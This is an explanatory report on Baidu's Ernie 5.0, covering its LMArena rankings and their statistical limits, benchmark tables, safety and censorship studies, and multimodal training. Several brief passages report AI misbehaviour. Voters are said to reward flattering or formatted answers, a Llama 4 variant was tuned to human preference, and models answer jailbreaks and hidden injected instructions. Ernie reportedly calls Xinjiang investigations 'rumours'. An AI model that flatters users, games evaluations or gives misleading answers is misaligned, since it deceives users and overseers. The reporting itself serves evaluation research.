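The mistake about first place may have come from one of LMArena's narrower rankings. One dated 21 December, also from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), used only 52,096 votes, about 1% of the site's total. It placed a Baidu model first, ahead of Google, with 1,503 points, but that model had only 179 votes, an interval of ±47 and a possible rank anywhere from 1st to 38th.

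The votes fit Baidu's description of the January version as an update. ERNIE-5.0-0110 scored 9 points more than preview-1203, which corresponds to an expected 51.3% of the vote in direct comparisons between the two. Their confidence intervals overlap, so users may have preferred the newer version slightly or not at all.

Baidu entered preview-1120 in November and preview-1220 in January on the separate ranking for prompts that include images. AITNT News (2026) showed preview-1220 second to Gemini 3 Pro in creative writing on that ranking, with a score of 1,336 ±45 from 176 votes.

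### The January version after more votes

ERNIE-5.0-0110 lost a few points as more people voted. CodeSOTA later listed it at 1,452 ±5 from about 19,000 votes, which is within the January interval but near the bottom.

Its rank fell much further, to 28th in MUFG's list by 8 April, two places above an Ernie 5.0 preview, mainly because other companies had released better models. On 22 November 2026 the leader was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026). If Ernie's score has stayed at about 1,452, users would now prefer Gemini's answer roughly six times in ten.

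## How much the LMArena ranking can prove

News reports cited the January ranking as showing that Ernie 5.0 was the best Chinese model and eighth in the world. The votes support the first claim much better than the second. But critics had objected to LMArena's methods before Ernie 5.0 existed, and some of their objections affect both claims.

### How secure each place was

Ernie led GLM-4.7, the next Chinese model, by 18 points. Ernie's score had a margin of error of 9 points and GLM-4.7's had one of 7. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is:

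√(9² + 7²) ≈ 11.4 points

The lead was well outside that margin. The standard error of the gap, the typical size of a chance error, is 11.4/1.96, or 5.8 points, so the lead was about three standard errors. If the two models had been equally good, Ernie would have led by that much about once in a thousand tries. Its first place among the Chinese models was therefore secure against chance error.

Ernie's eighth place was uncertain. It trailed the seventh-place model by 3 points and led GPT-5.1 (High), in ninth, by 1 point, and the margin of error on each gap is more than 10 points. Ernie had 4,829 votes, so about seven votes were worth one point. If 14 of its wins had been losses, it would have come ninth. Its lead over GLM-4.7 was more secure, since more than 130 wins would have had to be losses to erase it.

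Models near the top changed places even when no new model arrived. AI Info Trend's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.1 fifth with 1,467 points, in a copy of the ranking that probably dates from shortly before mid-January. By 16 January, Grok 4.1 had lost two points and Claude Opus 4.5 was fifth.

Ernie's ranking as "eighth in the world" also depends on whether one counts entries, models or companies. In the January list in MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), the seven entries above Ernie all come from Google, xAI and Anthropic. Three of those models appear twice, with and without "thinking". If both versions count as one model, Ernie ranks fifth. Among companies, Baidu ranks fourth, one point ahead of OpenAI.

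The claim "best Chinese model" is limited in a similar way, because LMArena ranks only the models on its site. Its changelog lists no new text model from ByteDance, the maker of Doubao, between August 2025 and Ernie's entry in January. According to Arena, ByteDance's Dola Seed 2.0 joined on 15 February, four days after Zhipu's GLM-5. Both ranked above Ernie in Arena's *Leaderboard Overview* from later in 2026. Ernie was therefore the highest-ranked Chinese model on the site in January, but it is unclear how ByteDance's best model at the time would have ranked.

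### Four entries in ten weeks

LMArena listed four text versions of Ernie 5.0 between 7 November and 14 January. Each extra version gives a company another chance at a lucky score, so if it advertises the highest one, some of that score is probably luck.

Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a company enters four versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,450. Each measured score has a standard error of 4.6 points, which is what Ernie's ±9 amounts to. Statisticians have worked out how far the highest of four random draws from a bell curve lies above the average: 1.03 standard errors. So the best-looking version is overstated by:

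1.03 × 4.6 ≈ 4.7 points

It scores about 1,455 on average, although it is no better than the other three. With 27 equally good versions, the score would be about 9 points too high.

New votes shrink this effect because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to them. Suppose the winning version's rating was 5 points too high after its first 4,800 votes, and the version then gets another 14,200. The new votes are right on average, so the overstatement falls to 5 × 4,800/19,000, or about 1.3 points.

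As one would expect from this, Ernie's score fell from 1,459 in mid-January to 1,452 after about 19,000 votes. If the scale did not shift as new opponents joined, the later votes alone must have put Ernie at about 1,450. Preview-1203 already had that score in January, so Baidu's last update may have made no difference to voters.

The later votes also make Ernie's first place among Chinese models slightly less certain. On all 19,000 votes, Ernie leads GLM-4.7's January score by 11 points, with a margin of error of 8.6. On the later votes alone, the lead is about 9 points and the margin of error is almost the same size. Ernie was still probably ahead, but the odds are far below a thousand to one. GLM-4.7 had joined the ranking only two weeks before Ernie, so its score may well have moved too.

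My hypothetical company is unlike Baidu in one respect: its four versions were equally good.

Baidu's four entries on 16 January ranged from 1,417 to 1,459 points, which is too wide a spread for luck. The newest version scored highest, as expected if Baidu's models were improving. All four entries were public, so anyone could see the weak ones, even if the press mostly wrote about the strong ones.

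### Private tests and unequal data

Private testing is a bigger problem. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million LMArena battles, the site's term for paired comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 companies and laboratories. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

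To test how much this could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger Aya model, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

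They also ran a simulation, but its results are hard to use because the reported figures conflict. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Arena (then still called LMArena) replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would vary, and that they had chosen this amount arbitrarily. In its own analysis, it estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible, since the method used above for Baidu's four entries gives about 13 points for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each.

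The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a distortion. If a company's versions really differ, choosing the best one can raise its score by far more than 11 points, but the company also releases a model that voters like better. LMArena considered this good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues worried that the company would choose the version best suited to LMArena, which may not be the best for anyone else.

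LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were consistent with each other. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can withdraw the copy with 1,052 points will publish the one with 1,069, and readers will never learn that there were two. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about LMArena's first response, which stressed that the site published a score only for the model a company released. Willison thought LMArena had skipped the paper's most interesting point, that companies could pick the best-scoring model and quietly drop the rest.

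Singh and colleagues' other main concern was unequal access to data. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all the data on the site and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A company that sees more of the users' prompts can train its models to answer prompts like them. When the researchers raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from such prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks.

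Arena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as the judge, so the experiment did not show that human voters would respond in the same way. It also said that open models had 40.9% of the data, and accused the paper of ignoring most of them. The paper's total is close to Arena's, at 38.6%, with 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source models.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own product. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later accepted *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In slides for the conference, Smith, Ermis and colleagues, from the same group, granted that large-scale user evaluation can be valuable if the operators do it properly.

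LMArena made several changes after the dispute. According to Arena, in July 2025 it began giving less weight to the most common kinds of battle, so that heavily sampled models would count for less. In September it introduced the "preliminary" label. In 2026 Arena released the full history of its published rankings as open data, so outsiders can trace how any listed model's score changed. But the history leaves out the scores that companies chose not to publish, which were the subject of the dispute.

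It is therefore unclear how many private versions of Ernie 5.0 Baidu tested. Private testing was common. By its own count, LMArena had carried out more than 300 pre-release evaluations by April 2025. As a rough upper limit, suppose Baidu tested 50 equally good versions and published the one that scored highest. With as many votes as Ernie had in January, that would add about 10 points to its score. Without those points, Ernie would still have been ahead of GLM-4.7, but by only 8 points, within the margin of error. The votes cast after the listing are the best protection against this effect, and they left Ernie narrowly ahead.

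### What voters reward

More votes make a score more precise, but they don't help if voters prefer the wrong answers. The best-known case is again Llama 4. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model that LMArena later described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. In response, LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection, added the publicly downloadable version, and tightened its rules.

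Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, wrote that this version answered the question "what time is it?" with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Surge also reviewed 500 LMArena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one about *The Wizard of Oz*, voters chose an answer that made up something Dorothy says.

The votes can't have been random, even though Surge's 52% disagreement rate is close to what coin flips would produce. Random votes would give every model about the same score, but on 16 January Baidu's lowest entry was 73 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which corresponds to Gemini winning about 60% of the votes between the two. Voters clearly shared some preferences, but accuracy may not have been one of them.

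Random votes do fairly little harm to the ranking. Suppose half of all users vote at random and the other half prefer model A to model B 60% of the time. A then gets 55% of the vote and stays ahead, though its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 35.

A shared bias is worse, because it can reverse the order. Suppose that 90% of users judge by accuracy and prefer model A 53% of the time, while the other 10% always vote for the friendlier answer, which is B's. B's share is:

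0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.523

So B wins with 52.3% of the vote, although A is more accurate. Ernie's lead over GLM-4.7 corresponds to about 53% of the vote, so a habit shared by one voter in ten could have produced that lead or hidden a larger one. There is no particular reason to think Ernie was the friendlier model, but the overall score cannot rule it out.

LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting deals with part of this problem. Its operators also noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and introduced "sentiment control" to separate an answer's tone from its substance. Flattery is harder to remove because a program can count words and headings, but to detect flattery it has to judge whether the user deserved the praise or whether the model agreed with a mistake. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned of a related risk, that developers would fit their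 models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

The ranking also depends on the prompts. LMArena sorted them in November 2025 and classed about a third as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, according to Arena. On an easy question, most leading models probably get the facts right, so voters choose by tone, clarity and layout. A ranking based on those votes is more useful to someone who wants help with a cover letter than to a hospital or a law firm, where one invented fact can matter more than pleasant prose.

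Models rank differently on other kinds of work. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 (High) was second in LMArena's separate ranking for web development, according to AI Info Trend, but no higher than 16th for text. LMArena listed versions of Ernie 5.0 for text and for prompts with images, but its changelog shows none for web development. Ernie's "eighth in the world" result was for chat, so a business that wanted a coding model could not learn much from it.

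### Changes to the votes and the formula

LMArena revised its vote filters on 13 January, the day before Ernie entered the ranking, but the change is unlikely to have helped Ernie much. The new filters applied to votes on every model, and all the scores in the 16 January table came after the revision. LMArena warned that scores based on few votes might move more than others, but Preview-1203's score barely changed. Pandaily reported 1,451 points for it in December, and it almost certainly had 1,450 after the revision. Comparisons with the first preview's 1,432 points from November are less reliable, because both the filters and the opponents had changed by January.

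The corrections of May 2026 concern a kind of vote that did not exist in January. In March, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. Besides the preference for the answer on the left, Arena found that voters favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation, perhaps because the new answer sounded more like the earlier ones.

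Neither correction shows that Ernie's January score was wrong. A preference for the left largely cancels out if each model appears there about half the time. The new votes involve longer conversations, harder prompts and more coding, which makes later scores harder to compare with January's. If Ernie's score rose or fell after May, the new mix of prompts could be the reason.

The January votes support the claim that ERNIE-5.0-0110 had the highest score for text answers, after adjustment for length and formatting, among the Chinese models LMArena listed on 16 January 2026. Its lead over GLM-4.7 corresponds to about 53% of the vote between the two, and is larger than sampling error would readily explain. Among all models, it ranked somewhere between third and fifteenth.

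## Text benchmarks run by Baidu and by outsiders

Benchmarks with known answers test correctness more directly than LMArena, where voters choose the answer they prefer, which may not be correct. Most of Ernie 5.0's scores on these benchmarks come from the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*. Baidu's ERNIE Team ran the tests with its internal software, ERNIE-Eval, so outsiders can't repeat them exactly. Outsiders have also tested the model much less than Baidu has, and their published scores are for the November preview.

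### The base model

The ERNIE Team first compared its base model with two open Chinese ones, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp-Base and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2-Base. A base model only continues text, so testers usually put a few solved examples before each question to show it what an answer looks like. The team used ten examples for factual questions and five for most exam questions.

Ernie scored highest on 19 of the 22 tests. Its lead was largest in factual recall. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, it scored 65.2%, against 51.7% for Kimi and 48.7% for DeepSeek. On Chinese SimpleQA, which asks factual questions in Chinese with a single right answer, it scored 90.1%, against 78.3% for Kimi and 74.2% for DeepSeek. It beat Kimi by 8 points on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Kimi came first on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of Chinese exam questions, and on MBPP+, a set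 of short Python exercises, each time by less than one point.

The team credited these results to training on all modalities together and sharing experts between them. Ernie's size is a simpler explanation. Baidu claims it has 2.4 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's model and about a trillion for Kimi K2. A bigger model can store more facts, so one would expect Ernie to remember more even without training on pictures and sound. The three models' training data also differed. The comparison shows that Baidu had built a strong base model, but not which design choice made it strong.

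### The finished model

After post-training, the ERNIE Team compared Ernie with four other models on 21 text benchmarks. All scores are percentages, and the highest in each row is in bold:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ernie 5.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | **74.01** | 28.02 | 54.00 | 51.30 | 69.33 |
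| Chinese SimpleQA | The same in Chinese | **86.03** | 72.37 | 76.50 | 75.10 | 84.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions at university level | 83.80 | 85.00 | 86.20 | **87.10** | 86.88 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 25.81 | 25.10 | 21.60 | 24.80 | **37.50** |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 86.36 | 82.40 | 86.40 | 85.70 | **91.90** |
| AIME 2025 | An American school mathematics competition | 89.06 | 93.10 | 88.00 | 94.60 | **95.00** |
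| HMMT 2025 | A harder competition run by Harvard and MIT students | 79.58 | 86.67 | 81.20 | 93.30 | **93.33** |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Recent programming-contest problems | 76.21 | 81.06 | 72.90 | 81.70 | **86.34** |
| HumanEval+ | Writing short Python functions | 94.48 | 90.80 | 94.50 | 92.70 | **95.12** |
| MBPP+ | Basic Python exercises | 82.54 | 81.48 | 73.80 | 83.10 | **86.21** |
| ZebraLogic | Logic-grid puzzles | 96.50 | 97.60 | 92.90 | **98.80** | 95.50 |
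| BBEH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 66.63 | 67.04 | 68.80 | 69.00 | **78.80** |
| IFEval | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 93.35 | 91.87 | 89.50 | **94.10** | 92.24 |
| MultiChallenge | Keeping to instructions through a long conversation | **65.98** | 42.43 | 51.50 | 58.30 | 62.50 |
| Multi-IF | Instructions that pile up over several turns and languages | **85.56** | 71.17 | 76.10 | 70.00 | 81.15 |
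| TAU2-Bench | Customer service using tools and company rules | 78.79 | 80.30 | 56.20 | 80.10 | **85.40** |
| ACEBench (English) | Choosing and calling the right tools | **87.70** | 81.40 | 80.90 | 79.30 | 80.90 |
| ACEBench (Chinese) | The same in Chinese | **89.60** | 83.40 | 87.50 | 83.60 | 85.00 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions correctly | 66.47 | 61.18 | 52.30 | 61.60 | **68.14** |
| BrowseComp-zh | Finding obscure facts on the Chinese web | 64.71 | **65.00** | 28.70 | 61.90 | 63.67 |
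| SpreadSheetBench | Editing real spreadsheets | 40.08 | 35.29 | 27.70 | 34.00 | **55.36** |

Ernie came first on six tests, all of them about factual recall, multi-part instructions or tool calls. It came last on MMLU-Pro, HMMT and BBEH, and fourth on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so it is weaker at problems that need a long chain of correct steps.

Ernie's lead of nearly 5 points over Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA is unlikely to be due to chance, because the benchmark has 4,326 questions. Results were more mixed on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools or takes several actions. Ernie was clearly ahead on ACEBench, but Gemini 3 Pro beat it by 15 points on SpreadSheetBench, which is probably closer to what an office would want from such a model.

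The ERNIE Team claimed more than its own table supports. It wrote that Ernie "consistently matches or outperforms" DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on most general reasoning, mathematics and coding benchmarks. Of the table's ten benchmarks in those areas, from MMLU-Pro down to BBEH, Ernie beat GPT-5 on three, DeepSeek on four and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five.

Two of Ernie's losses to Gemini 2.5 Pro were by 0.04 points, on GPQA-Diamond, and 0.02 points, on HumanEval+. Every score in the Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 columns ends in a zero, which suggests that the team had those scores to only one decimal place. If Ernie's scores are rounded the same way, those two losses become ties, so Ernie matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven of the ten benchmarks, and the claim is true of that model. If any gap of less than two points counts as a match, the claim is also true of DeepSeek, but Ernie still loses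 to GPT-5 on six of the ten.

The rounding may also mean that the team copied those two columns from published results or from its own earlier tests, instead of running all five models side by side. Some of the smaller gaps could then come from different settings, such as how long each model was allowed to reason.

A broader claim would have been easier to support. Over all 21 rows, Ernie beat GPT-5 on 12, DeepSeek on 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16, but Gemini 3 Pro on only nine.

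Baidu also chose which models to compare Ernie with. The table, published in February 2026, uses GPT-5, which OpenAI had by then replaced with GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2. It has no Claude model, although two versions of Claude Opus 4.5 ranked above Ernie on LMArena, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese rival. But Baidu did include Gemini 3 Pro, which beat Ernie on most of the tests, and this suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter its own model.

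### What changed in post-training

Six of the benchmarks appear in both comparisons, and they show roughly where Ernie's lead over DeepSeek shrank or disappeared. On LiveCodeBench, Ernie's base model was 7 points ahead of DeepSeek's, but the finished model was 5 points behind. On MMLU-Pro, a 7-point lead became a deficit of about 1 point. On Chinese SimpleQA, which mostly tests recall, Ernie's lead only fell from 16 points to 14.

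Ernie's LiveCodeBench score rose from 31.9% to 76.2%, but DeepSeek's rose more, from 24.9% to 81.1%. The finished models can reason at length before they answer, so the most likely explanation is that DeepSeek had taught its model to reason better, and that Ernie's weakness in competition problems comes from post-training rather than from gaps in what it learned earlier.

The ERNIE Team gave a similar account in milder terms, suggesting that Baidu had emphasised "robust and balanced capability development" over competition-style tasks. It conceded a "moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning. The explanation may be right, but the scores can't confirm it, because a team that had tried to win at HMMT and failed would have got the same ones.

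The team also wrote that post-training had further improved factual recall, giving SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA as examples. Its base-model results don't include SimpleQA, and the Chinese SimpleQA score fell from 90.1% to 86.0% after post-training. These results don't support the claim of improvement, but they aren't good evidence that post-training weakened recall either, because the ten solved examples may have helped the base model.

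### Second in mathematics by votes, last at HMMT

The Decoder reported in January that Ernie ranked second in mathematics on LMArena, but in Baidu's own tests it came fourth of five on AIME and last on HMMT. It solved about 24 of the 30 HMMT problems on average, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 28. LMArena voters still ranked Ernie above Gemini 3 Pro.

Luck could explain part of this, since Ernie's mathematics score rested on only about 315 votes. A gap of four problems out of thirty is also only suggestive. But Ernie also trailed GPT-5 on AIME, by between one and two problems.

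The kind of question probably matters more. People often ask chatbots for help with math homework or a calculation at work, and a model that solves 89% of AIME problems will get nearly all of these right, as will its rivals. When both answers are correct, the voter picks the one that is easier to follow.

Here is a made-up example of how far this could go. Suppose that 80% of mathematics prompts are so easy that both models always solve them, and that voters prefer Ernie's explanation 55% of the time when both answers are right. On the other 20%, Ernie is right 80% of the time and its rival 93%, independently of each other. Voters always choose a correct answer over a wrong one, and split evenly if both are wrong. Ernie's share of the vote on the hard prompts is:

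0.80 × 0.93 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.07 + 0.20 × 0.07 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47

Its share overall is:

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.47 ≈ 0.53

In this example, Ernie wins 53% of the vote, a lead of more than 20 points on LMArena's scale, although it is much worse at hard problems. The example also assumes that voters can tell which answer is wrong. Someone who can't solve a problem may not notice, which would give presentation even more weight. LMArena adjusts for length and formatting, but those are only part of what makes an explanation clear.

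A difference in model version is a weaker explanation. LMArena voters used ERNIE-5.0-0110, while the technical report lists its scores under "ERNIE 5.0", so the two may not be identical. However, the November preview scored 85% on AIME in an outside test, only 4 points below Baidu's later result. Updates of that size would not make a model that comes last at HMMT one of the best in the world.

Easy prompts and good presentation, with some luck, therefore seem the best explanation for the high mathematics ranking in January. Baidu had lost that place by April, when Arena (2026) announced that the later Ernie 5.1 ranked ninth in mathematics, against newer competition. The January votes are some evidence that Ernie 5.0 can explain a topic such as integration by parts well, but the competition scores are a better guide to how it handles olympiad problems.

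### Tests by outsiders

The most useful outside results come from Artificial Analysis, which tested the November preview. Two model catalogues, Design for Online and Opper, list the results. The table sets the scores from Artificial Analysis beside Baidu's:

| Benchmark | Baidu, Ernie 5.0 | Artificial Analysis, November preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 83% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.4% | 77.7% |
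| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 89.1% | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| TAU2-Bench | 78.8% | 83.9% |

Baidu's scores and the outside scores agree on MMLU-Pro and are fairly close on AIME. The outside scores are higher on LiveCodeBench and TAU2-Bench, but the tests probably differed. LiveCodeBench gains new problems over time, and Opper labels its TAU2 result as covering only the telecoms part.

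The gaps on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are harder to dismiss. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the 8.7-point gap is about 17 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the preview got half the score Baidu later reported. Baidu may have improved the model between November and January, or tested it under more favourable conditions. Running both versions under the same conditions would show which.

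The preview did badly on two tests that Baidu's table omits. It scored 41.4% on IFBench, which checks whether a model can follow unusual instructions. That is far below Ernie's 93% on IFEval, but developers have known IFEval's types of instruction since 2023 and can train models to follow them. The preview also scored 6.7% on a test of reasoning over very long documents. The score is so low that a technical fault is more likely than a real weakness. For example, if the version tested accepted only 64,000 tokens, many of the documents would not have fitted.

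Artificial Analysis also combines its results into a single Intelligence Index. A May 2026 entry on Design for Online gives the preview 29.1 points and ranks it 105th of 365 models. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index, GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. If the 29.1 is from that version, as the date suggests, the preview was far behind the leaders, much further than LMArena's votes implied. Scores from different versions are not comparable, however. Opper lists the same model with 14.3 points on what it calls a previous version.

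Tests by Chinese institutions cover Baidu's earlier models. The University of Hong Kong's business school compared general-purpose and reasoning models, including Ernie 4.5-Turbo and Ernie X1-Turbo. SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmarking group, tested how well ten models followed precise instructions in Chinese. Ernie X1.1 scored 75.51, the highest of the Chinese models, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *How Wenxin X1.1 Tops China’s LLMs on the New SuperCLUE-CPIF Benchmark*. Baidu had an obvious reason to publicise the result, but an outside group ran the test. The result makes Ernie 5.0's high scores on MultiChallenge and Multi-IF more believable, since Baidu's models were already good at this kind of task. The IFBench result is evidence against this, and neither test used the January version.

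### Safety and censorship

The only safety score in Baidu's technical report comes from the audio tests. AdvBench is a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, such as asking for help with a crime. Ernie refused all but four of them in the spoken version, for a score of 99.23%.

This result shows little because the test is too easy. All the models in Baidu's comparison scored above 98%. Ernie's base model scored 98.65%, or 513 refusals, before any of the post-training in which developers normally teach a model what to refuse, and post-training added three more refusals.

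A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised, for example, as fiction or role-play. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) compared models with and without jailbreaks, and several of Ernie's Chinese rivals did much worse with them. Kimi K2 gave harmful answers to 1.3% of plain requests and 18% of jailbreak attempts. For a January version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the rate rose from 0.3% to 11%, while GLM-4.7's fell from 3% to 2.4%. A model's record on plain requests, the only kind in AdvBench, was therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to a determined user.

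Some developers now publish far more safety results. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, covers 88 safety tasks in chat, with 16,458 scored answers per model, and 311 tasks in which the model worked as an agent in a browser, a file system or a coding environment. Some of the agent tasks hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Baidu promotes Ernie 5.0 for planning and tool use, but AdvBench doesn't measure how a model handles such instructions, which a business would want to know before letting it read incoming email.

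Political censorship is better documented, though for older versions of Ernie. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The differences shrank for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain them. Pan and Xu cautioned that their study does not prove regulation caused the behaviour. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the refusal rates as 30–60% for the Chinese models and 0–3% for the Western ones.

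Reporters Without Borders put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to Ernie, Qwen and DeepSeek. Its report, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, omits the version of Ernie tested. DeepSeek refused most often, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. When asked about the camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang, Ernie called the investigations by news media and human-rights groups "rumours" made up by hostile forces. Switching to English, French or Japanese made almost no difference.

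Some censorship happens outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025, including one on Baidu's website. They entered 80 sensitive questions five times each in English, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese, and recorded the traffic between the browser and each company's servers. They found filters separate from the model, some of which blocked questions before the model answered, while others acted on search results or on answers in progress. In some cases nearly the whole answer had reached the user's computer before the service withheld it.

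A test through a chat website therefore measures the model and its filters together, and the same model might answer differently through an API. Ernie 5.0 came out under the same Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". It probably has similar limits, but the size of the effect is unknown. Ernie's best benchmark result, on SimpleQA, shows that it knows many facts, but users may not see those on sensitive subjects.

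### Where these benchmarks stand now

Most of the tests in Baidu's table no longer separate the best models. A comparison of unclear origin, posted on AlphaNeural, lists seven mid-2026 models scoring between 94.6% and 99.2% on AIME 2026, the following year's competition. On GPQA-Diamond, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored 93.6%, compared with Ernie's 86.4%. Humanity's Last Exam still left room for improvement, with scores without tools ranging from 31% to 49.8%. Ernie's 25.8% was second only to Gemini 3 Pro in Baidu's table but would have been the lowest in this comparison.

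Testers now use harder tests. The current Artificial Analysis index combines nine, and Humanity's Last Exam, in a revised form, is the only benchmark from Baidu's table among them. The other eight include tests of working in a computer terminal, software engineering, business automation and reading professional documents.

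## How text, images, video and sound become one prediction task

The ERNIE Team partly credited Ernie 5.0's text scores to training on all four modalities together. Baidu also says this joint training sets the model apart. According to China Daily, Wu Tian told reporters at the January launch that most of the industry uses "late fusion" for multimodal models and that Ernie 5.0 does not.

### Late fusion and its drawback

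In late fusion, developers train a separate network for each modality and then connect them. They usually start from a finished language model and attach an *encoder*, a network that turns a picture or a recording into lists of numbers the language model can use. If the system has to produce pictures or speech, they also attach a generator.

Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of this kind. A vision encoder with 540 million parameters and an audio encoder with 650 million feed a 30-billion-parameter language model, which generates the answer as text. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, produces codes for speech, and a small network turns those codes into sound. The system takes text, images, video and sound as input but produces only text and speech.

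Late fusion is popular because training a language model is expensive, and this approach lets a company reuse one that already works. But further training on pictures changes the parameters that hold the model's knowledge of text, so the model may get better at describing photographs and worse at arithmetic. Alibaba's team wrote that gains in one modality often come with losses in others, and the ERNIE Team calls this the "ability seesaw".

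The ERNIE Team also objected to late fusion because the generator usually learns by a different method from the language model, so learning to draw a bicycle does little to help the system recognise one.

Baidu trained Ernie 5.0's main network, the *backbone*, from scratch on text, images, video and audio together, so its parameters never became specialized for text alone. This required turning all four modalities into sequences that the same network could learn to predict.

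### Groups of tokens

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* calls the training task "next-group-of-tokens prediction". At each step, the model predicts a group of tokens from all the groups before it. In text, a group is a single token, as in an ordinary language model. In an image, a group is all the tokens at one level of detail. In a recording, it is all the codes for one short slice of sound.

For text, the team added *multi-token prediction*, in which the model also learns to predict tokens further ahead. After "The capital of", it has to predict both "Peru" and the "is" that follows. This gives it more to learn from each sentence. It can also speed up writing, because the model can draft several tokens and then check them together instead of producing them one by one. The team weighted the extra predictions at 0.3 in the training penalty at first and 0.1 later, so the next token always mattered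 most.

The penalties for different modalities are naturally on different scales. If a typical penalty were 2 for text and 20 for images, training would mostly improve image prediction. The team rescaled the penalties to the same range to prevent this.

### Images, from coarse to fine

Suppose a program divides a picture of a landscape into a 16 × 16 grid of tokens. A model could predict these 256 tokens one at a time, row by row, like text on a page. That takes 256 steps, and the model has to finish the sky before it starts on the ground.

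Ernie 5.0 uses next-scale prediction, a method from *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024). The model first predicts a very coarse version of the whole picture, then a finer one, and so on. With grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, it predicts more tokens in total:

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341

But it predicts all the tokens in a grid at once, so it needs only five steps instead of 256.

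Each finer grid stores corrections to the picture so far. Suppose a strip of four patches has brightness values 10, 14, 30 and 34. The coarsest scale stores their average, 22. The next stores −10 for the left half and +10 for the right, which gives 12 and 32. The finest stores −2, +2, −2 and +2, and adding all three scales gives the original four values. Real image tokens stand for lists of numbers rather than single brightness values, but the lists add up in the same way.

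When the model predicts a whole grid at once, it picks each token independently of its picks for the others. If green and blue eyes are both likely for a cat, the model could give it one of each. The method still works reasonably well in practice because the coarser scales have usually determined such details already.

In the example, 256 of the 341 tokens (75%) belong to the finest grid. If every token counted equally, training would mostly reward fine texture, even though a mistake in the first few tokens can ruin the whole picture. The ERNIE Team therefore gave the early scales extra weight.

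### Video, frame by frame

Ernie 5.0 treats an image as a video with one frame. For a longer video, it goes through all the scales of the first frame, then all the scales of the second, and so on. At each step it predicts:

P(scale k of frame t | all earlier frames, the coarser scales of frame t, the prompt)

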